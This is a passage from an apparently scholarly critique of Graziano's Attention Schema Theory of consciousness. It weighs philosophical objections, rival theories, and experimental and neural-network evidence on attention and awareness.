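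"I know it because I feel it" is circular, but people's other basic sources of evidence have the same problem. Someone who believes there is an apple on the table because she can see it cannot prove that her eyes work by looking again, but she is entitled to believe in the apple until she has a reason to doubt her eyes. Likewise, the appeal to feeling will not convince anyone who already doubts introspection, but that does not make it wrong. Graziano needs a separate reason to think that introspection fails here.

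Schurger and Graziano compare qualia to ghosts. If scientists fully explained why people believe in ghosts, and every search for a ghost found nothing, there would seem to be nothing left to explain. They then imagine aliens without qualia who examine human brains. The aliens find only cells, and they can explain why humans insist that they have qualia. By Occam's razor, the aliens should conclude that humans don't have qualia.

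Like Graziano's argument that a feeling would have to act on neurons, this argument is weaker against Brown and LeDoux, who say that experience is brain activity. If they are right, the aliens have already found experience but failed to recognise it.

Schurger and Graziano discuss the idea that consciousness is identical to some physical process, as water is identical to H2O. They reply that scientists can examine water from the outside but have no such data about consciousness. But this lack of data makes it as hard to disprove the identity as to prove it. Anyone who proposes an identity should still explain why it holds for one brain process and not another, and higher-order theorists have not done this to everyone's satisfaction.

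Schurger and Graziano also draw a comparison with ancient scholars who wondered how the sun was put out each evening and relit each morning. Those scholars were asking the wrong question and could make progress only by replacing it. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but the Earth's rotation explains why the sun appears to cross the sky without explaining the appearance away. Realists about consciousness say they always wanted an explanation of the appearance itself, the way the apple looks to someone.

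Graziano answers that there is only information describing such an appearance. John Bargh, the other reviewer of the 2024 article, asked why people need to be aware of their model of themselves. Graziano replied that people are never aware of it. He said that if his model described a squirrel living in his skull, he would believe the squirrel was there and say so, but nobody would ask why he needed one.

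Graziano was also blunter about what this means than he had been in 2020. When Pitts asked whether attention and a model of it would be enough for consciousness, Graziano called the question mistaken. He said that a system with only those parts "would lack an inner feeling, just as we do", and would also be unable to think or say that it had one. This is hard to reconcile with the assurance that someone is home, unless that assurance doesn't imply any inner feeling.

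So explaining the belief does not by itself explain the experience. Schurger and Graziano come close to saying this when they concede that AST leaves consciousness unexplained if the word means qualia. If AST is correct, people can't cite their own certainty as proof of something non-physical. But to claim that there is nothing else to explain, Graziano must also rule out physical theories of experience.

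### The proposal's standing since 2022

In 2020 Graziano presented the other theories as partial views of one mechanism. Two years later, Schurger and Graziano argued that most of them were not theories. They distinguished laws, which describe, from theories, which explain. Newton's law of gravity gives the force between two masses without explaining why that force exists, while Einstein explained it by the curvature of space and time. Schurger and Graziano grouped the workspace, higher-order and integrated information theories with Newton's law. The workspace theory, for example, is a good explanation of the attentional blink, in which people miss a second target shown soon after a first, but it does not explain why broadcasting information should come with experience.

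They argue that AST does qualify as a theory, since it explains why people are certain that they have experiences. They admit that this is a different thing to explain, and call the difference "a feature of AST, not a bug". But competing theories can then qualify in the same way. The workspace theory, for example, explains how information becomes available for speech and memory.

Other researchers still treat the theories as separate. The survey on infant consciousness described above listed them as distinct choices. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 public debate at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. The organisers included the workspace, higher-order, integrated information, recurrent processing and predictive processing theories, but not AST or illusionism. Mudrik and colleagues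 say that the five don't represent the whole field, so the omission isn't a judgement on AST, but it suggests that few people regard AST as the standard model.

They concluded that "there is more controversy than agreement". The theorists could not agree on which states are conscious. When a person fails to notice something because their attention is elsewhere, supporters of recurrent processing theory say the person still consciously saw it, while workspace and higher-order theorists say the person did not. Dehaene partly agreed with Schurger and Graziano. He said that none of the current accounts, including his own, was developed enough to be called a theory, and he suggested "framework" or "hypothesis" instead. But he proposed more precise models of the mechanisms, not a change in what the accounts are supposed to explain.

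All the theorists said they were trying to explain experience itself, an aim that Graziano's reconciliation requires them to give up. The workspace and higher-order theorists treated people's reports as a way of measuring experience.

Stephen Fleming, who spoke for the higher-order theories, thought they shared some ground with the workspace theory even without AST. Both hold that consciousness requires an interaction between representations of the world and higher-order processes. His own model can reproduce the sudden ignition of brain activity that workspace theorists emphasise, although he interprets it as a sign of prediction error rather than broadcasting. But he also pointed out that, on the higher-order view, the brain can broadcast information widely and use it to control behaviour while the person remains unconscious of it. Workspace theorists deny this, so an experiment could in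 principle show that one of the two theories is wrong.

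## Whether attention is the right foundation, and what experiments show

Graziano's way of joining the workspace and higher-order theories depends on two claims about the attention schema. The first is that the brain builds a model of its own attention, and the second is that this model is the source of what people say about their awareness. The first could be true without the second, since the brain can regulate something, such as blood pressure, without giving anyone beliefs about an inner essence. Most of the experiments test only the first claim.

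### The resemblance between awareness and attention

Graziano and colleagues list seven properties that attention shares with awareness as people ordinarily describe it:

1. Both have a target. A person attends to something and is aware of something.
2. Both belong to an agent. A brain attends, and awareness implies an "I" who is aware.
3. Both are selective and take in only a little of the available information.
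4. Both come in degrees. A person can be intensely aware of one thing and slightly aware of another.
5. Both cover the same range, which includes thoughts, emotions and memories as well as the five senses.
6. Both affect decisions and behaviour.
7. Both involve deep processing, which in the case of awareness people describe as the mind seizing on something.

Attention and awareness also rise and fall together. In experiments on inattentional blindness, people whose attention is elsewhere fail to notice things in plain view. To produce attention without awareness, researchers usually need stimuli that draw attention but are too faint or too well masked to reach awareness. Graziano and colleagues knew of no clear evidence for awareness without attention. Memory and decision-making do not follow awareness in this way, since a person can be just as conscious while idly watching the street as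 while choosing or remembering something.

In 2024 Graziano set three tests for whatever process lies behind people's reports of consciousness. It must be able to affect neurons, it must resemble consciousness as people describe it, and it must change when their reports change. Attention does well on all three, but it would do equally well if it simply caused awareness. To show that awareness is a model of attention, Graziano needs evidence that the brain uses it as one. Here he relies on the engineering principle that a controller works better with a model of what it controls.

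Attention is harder to control than an arm because it can narrow, spread, or settle on a colour or a memory. In his reply to the commentators, Graziano says a model of attention would track its speed, breadth and intensity, whether something grabbed it or the person directed it, whether a distraction is drawing some of it away, and how it will affect memory and action. If awareness is this model, people should still be able to attend to a stimulus they are unaware of, but should control that attention badly.

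### Attention without awareness

One result Graziano relies on came from researchers who were not testing his theory. Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe (2006), in *Greater disruption due to failure of inhibitory control on an ambiguous distractor*, gave people a task and added irrelevant motion to the display. People performed worse when the motion was too weak to notice than when they could see it. Brain scans showed that the unnoticed motion produced more activity in the visual cortex, and less in the lateral prefrontal cortex, than visible motion did.

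It seems odd that people give more attention to a distraction they cannot see. Graziano's interpretation is that the attention schema fails to register that some attention is going to the motion, so the brain cannot pull that attention back. But the unnoticed motion was also physically weaker, and the prefrontal cortex may need a signal of a certain strength before it suppresses a distraction. That explanation does not require a model of attention.

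Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, measured how much attention a shape drew when it served as a cue in a spatial attention task. To hide the cue from awareness, they masked it with a second shape. When people were unaware of the cue, it drew the same amount of attention overall, but that attention fluctuated more over time. Only people who saw the cue could hold their attention on it when it was useful or suppress that attention when it was not.

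Graziano's laboratory later ran experiments with a cue that predicted where a target would appear. People who saw the cue but never realised that it was predictive still learned to shift their attention to the right place. When they could not see the cue, it still drew their attention, but they were less able to make the learned shift. Control of attention therefore seems to depend on awareness of the cue, but people do not need to understand the rule. This fits a model that works automatically.

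Graziano concluded from results like these in 2022 that "consciousness is necessary for the control of attention", and that without it control almost entirely breaks down. The experiments support a close connection between the two, but the workspace theory predicts much the same. If a stimulus never reaches the workspace, the systems that plan and control behaviour have little information about it, so they cannot manage attention to it well. Graziano and colleagues acknowledged in the 2020 paper that their findings did not prove AST and that other explanations were possible.

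Newer work has the same ambiguity. *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* (2026) reports three experiments with cues shown to one eye. The cues produced a brief benefit specific to that eye after 100 milliseconds, although people could not tell in a screening test which eye had received the cue. The researchers did not repeat the screening afterwards, so some people may have learned to tell. They use the workspace theory to explain the result as attention acting before information becomes conscious. The result fits AST equally well, but the experiments tested reflexive attention, not whether people can control attention without awareness.

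### Models of other people's attention

There is better evidence that people model other people's attention. In one study that Graziano and colleagues describe, people watched a video of an actor attending to an object. Without being asked, they registered whether the object had caught the actor's attention or the actor had chosen to attend to it. They could not have worked this out from the direction of the actor's gaze alone.

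In another experiment, by Guterstam, Graziano and others, participants saw a face gazing at an object and judged how the object might tip over. Their answers suggested that they were treating the gaze as a gentle force pushing on the object. The effect disappeared when the face wore a blindfold or was turned away, or when the researchers said the person was attending to something farther off. When questioned, participants showed no sign of knowing that they had done this.

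Later studies found that looking at a face gazing at an object produces a weak motion signal in the viewer's brain, as if something were moving from the face to the object. The signal is strong enough to cause a motion after-effect and to activate area MT, which processes motion. It may also help people judge attention, since hiding a faint motion signal of this kind in pictures of several faces changed people's judgments of which face was paying more attention.

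These findings are good evidence that the brain can model attention in a way that is physically false but useful. They are weaker evidence about awareness, because the brain seems to add a beam to the picture, and people do not usually describe their own experience as a beam. Graziano still has to show that the same machinery models a person's own attention, and that this model leads the person to claim to have an experience.

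### The temporoparietal junction

Graziano looks for that machinery in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. He reports that activity there tends to rise most when people work out what others are attending to. Parts of the TPJ are also active in connection with a person's own attention and with how attention interacts with reported awareness.

Networks for many other functions pass through the same region, so overlapping activity does not show that a single model does all three jobs. One of the laboratory's imaging studies also found no significant awareness-related activity along the intraparietal sulcus, a region traditionally associated with controlling attention. This result gives no direct evidence that the brain uses the model to run the controller, though the two might be in different places.

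Damage to the right TPJ causes the most severe form of hemispatial neglect, in which patients lose awareness of one side of space and the ability to direct their attention there. Their brains still respond to things on that side, and the early response is quite normal. Those things can also influence what patients do. AST predicts this combination, because losing the schema should impair both awareness and control of attention. But the damage may also impair attention directly, and that may be why patients lose awareness. We therefore can't tell from neglect whether they have lost the schema or attention itself.

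### Artificial agents with an attention schema

Researchers can add a model of attention to an artificial network, or remove it, without deliberately changing anything else. In 2021 Wilterson and Graziano trained an agent to follow a ball falling through a grid of random black pixels and catch it with a paddle. The agent had a movable window of "attention" that removed the noise inside it. The researchers also gave it a hard-wired schema, a display of where the window was. The agent needed the schema to learn to control its attention.

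Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether an agent could learn an attention schema. They gave it an extra display containing a black square, which it could move independently of the attention window. With half the pixels black on average, the trained agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking the ball and 1.73 out of 2 for catching it. When the square moved at random, the scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03. An agent trained without the display scored −0.39 and −0.84.

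The square followed the window imperfectly, but it gave the agent hints about the window's position. A separate network could locate the window 60% of the time from the agent's view of the grid alone, and 81% of the time when it also had the spare display. An agent with a hard-wired copy of the window performed no better, so these hints were enough.

The schema was more useful at intermediate levels of noise than at very low or very high levels. When every pixel outside the window was black, for example, the agent could see where its attention was and hardly needed the square. This counts against Graziano's stronger claim that attention can be controlled well only with a separate model. Piefke and colleagues suggest that a larger network, or one with a memory, might need the schema less. The agent also had a lot of help developing a schema, because the square was the same size as the window,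 started in the same place and could move in only three directions. The experiment still supports a more limited version of the engineering argument, that a controller benefits from a model when it cannot easily tell what its attention is doing.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) examined the theory's social side in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, using transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. All the networks learned to sort pictures into two categories, and those with a schema also learned to predict their own attention. The researchers then retrained the last part of each "receiver" network to tell genuine records of a "sender" network's attention from scrambled ones. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

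| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Each figure is an average of 27 scores. A schema in the sender made far more difference than one in the receiver (partial eta squared of 0.57 versus 0.09). Having a schema mainly made a network easier for other networks to read. It helped much less with reading others, the ability AST emphasises. When the sender had no schema, a receiver with a schema scored less than two points higher than a receiver without one.

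Farrell and colleagues suggest that networks become simpler and more regular when they learn to predict themselves. But in their design, the networks with a schema also set some of their attention scores to zero. The resulting sparser pattern may be easier to tell from a scrambled one, whether or not the network has learned to predict anything. The researchers checked whether the schema gave a general advantage and found no significant difference in sorting pictures or in learning a second sorting task, but those checks don't rule out an effect of sparseness.

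In a second test, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together, gaining reward for each new pixel and losing some when both chose the same pixel. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner stayed cautious. This again suggests that having a schema made a network predictable.

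None of these networks could report anything about its own experience, so the experiments show some benefits of modelling attention but cannot show that such a model would lead a system to claim to be conscious. To test that, researchers would need something like network C in Graziano's thought experiment, which turns the information into speech.

### Awareness without an attention schema

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in his 2020 commentary, accepts that people have something like an attention schema. He considers it a special case of an idea he has defended since 1993, that the brain models the relation between a subject and whatever the subject is directed at, including goals and abstract ideas. But he argues that consciousness can occur without any such model, and that this "immediately falsifies" AST. He gives three examples:

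- In non-dual awareness, which people report mostly from meditation, there is no division between subject and object, no sense of time or place, and no focus or control of attention.
- In complete ego-dissolution, which drugs such as DMT can cause, the sense of self disappears.
- In lucid dreamless sleep, people seem to have some conscious experience without a dream and without any sign of attention.

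Metzinger thinks a standard model should start from the simplest form of experience, which he takes to be bare wakefulness. The brain has to regulate its level of arousal, which produces tonic alertness, a lasting capacity to pay attention. He proposes that minimal consciousness is the brain's model of this alertness. This model represents a space in which the organism could come to know things, without yet representing anyone who knows them.

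Graziano anticipated cases in which awareness and attention seem not to match. He says that attention can be directed inwards, so a lack of attention to the outside world proves little. He also says that any model sometimes misrepresents its object. The brain's model of the arm, or arm schema, is wrong when someone feels a phantom limb, but this error does not refute the idea that the brain has such a schema. Mismatches between awareness and attention, he says, are most likely during meditation, under drugs and at the edge of sleep.

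The comparison with a phantom limb answers only part of Metzinger's objection. A phantom limb is a schema without an arm, so the comparison could explain awareness without attention, but Metzinger claims that the schema is missing too. Graziano could respond with his own analysis of the sentence "I am aware of X", in which the attention schema supplies only "am aware of". If the models behind "I" and "X" shut down, what remains might closely resemble awareness with no subject or object. Metzinger notes that Graziano had described something close to this in an earlier book. But that schema would no longer represent an agent or a target, so it would lack two of the seven properties that suggested awareness is a model of attention.

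The evidence for these states also comes largely from people's later reports, and someone who remembers no focus of attention may still have had one. *Conscious experience and emotion* (2026), which defends a theory that consciousness requires attention, argues that supposed counterexamples confuse attention with the control of attention. On this argument, a meditator might give up control but still attend to something. That would help AST, but finding some attention wherever there is awareness becomes less significant as the theory's defenders recognise more kinds of attention.

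Metzinger's alternative, a model of alertness, might explain the difference between being awake and being unconscious. But alertness changes slowly, while awareness can move from an apple to a ringing phone in a moment. The model does not explain why an alert person is aware of the phone and not the apple, a point on which AST is much better.

### Other models of the self

Frankish accepts most of AST but thought that it left out feeling. In a passage reproduced in SelfAwarePatterns' *The response schema*, he proposes that information entering the workspace prepares the body and mind to react in many ways at once. He imagines the brain summarising this pattern as a shape whose dimensions include approach or retreat, fighting or yielding, and arousal or depression, then attaching the summary to whatever the person is perceiving. In pain, the summary of many strong urges to avoid it would appear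 to introspection as an indescribable awfulness.

Graziano called the idea "excellent" and said people do use such models. But he did not think they track awareness as attention does, which is the reasoning behind his spark-plug comparison.

Frankish's proposal is speculative, but it may explain more of what AST is meant to explain than Graziano allows. If a summary of reactions can make an experience seem indescribable, the attention schema is not the only source of the mystery. The proposal might also explain why the belief that Canberra is in Australia, Chalmers's example, doesn't seem mysterious, which a lack of physical detail does not explain. Most people react very little to that fact, so a response schema would have little to represent.

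Prinz (2020), in *The social roots of consciousness*, disagrees with Graziano about where self-models come from. Both think that people's ideas about other minds shape how they understand their own. Graziano and his colleagues treat those ideas as misleading, while Prinz argues that they help create consciousness. In Prinz's view, people first see others as selves who direct their actions at things, and may need to do this before they can have conscious experience themselves.

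If Prinz is right, an animal that controls its attention well but cannot understand other minds might not be conscious, although on Graziano's account it would already have an attention schema.

### What would count against the theory

Graziano expects some mismatches between attention and awareness, so a single case of awareness without attention would not persuade him to give up AST. He says the important evidence is that awareness follows attention closely, but he does not say how much mismatch would be too much. Frequent mismatches in healthy, alert people looking at clearly visible things would be hard for him to dismiss, since he explains the exceptions mostly by unusual states and faint stimuli.

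Graziano's claim about control is easier to test. The main prediction of AST would be false if people could hold, suppress and redirect their attention to a stimulus just as well when they were unaware of the stimulus as when they were aware of it. A patient who lost every ability that depends on modelling attention but still reported experiences as before would count equally against the theory.

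A positive test would need to alter the attention schema while leaving attention and the strength of the stimulus unchanged, then check whether people's reports of awareness changed. Nobody can yet do this in people, because researchers have no agreed way to measure the schema separately from those reports. A doctor examining a patient with a phantom limb can see that the arm is missing and ask what it feels like. Researchers studying attention can measure it, but they mostly have to infer the state of the schema from what people say they are aware of. If attention and reported awareness disagree, the schema may have made a mistake, or awareness may not be a model of attention.
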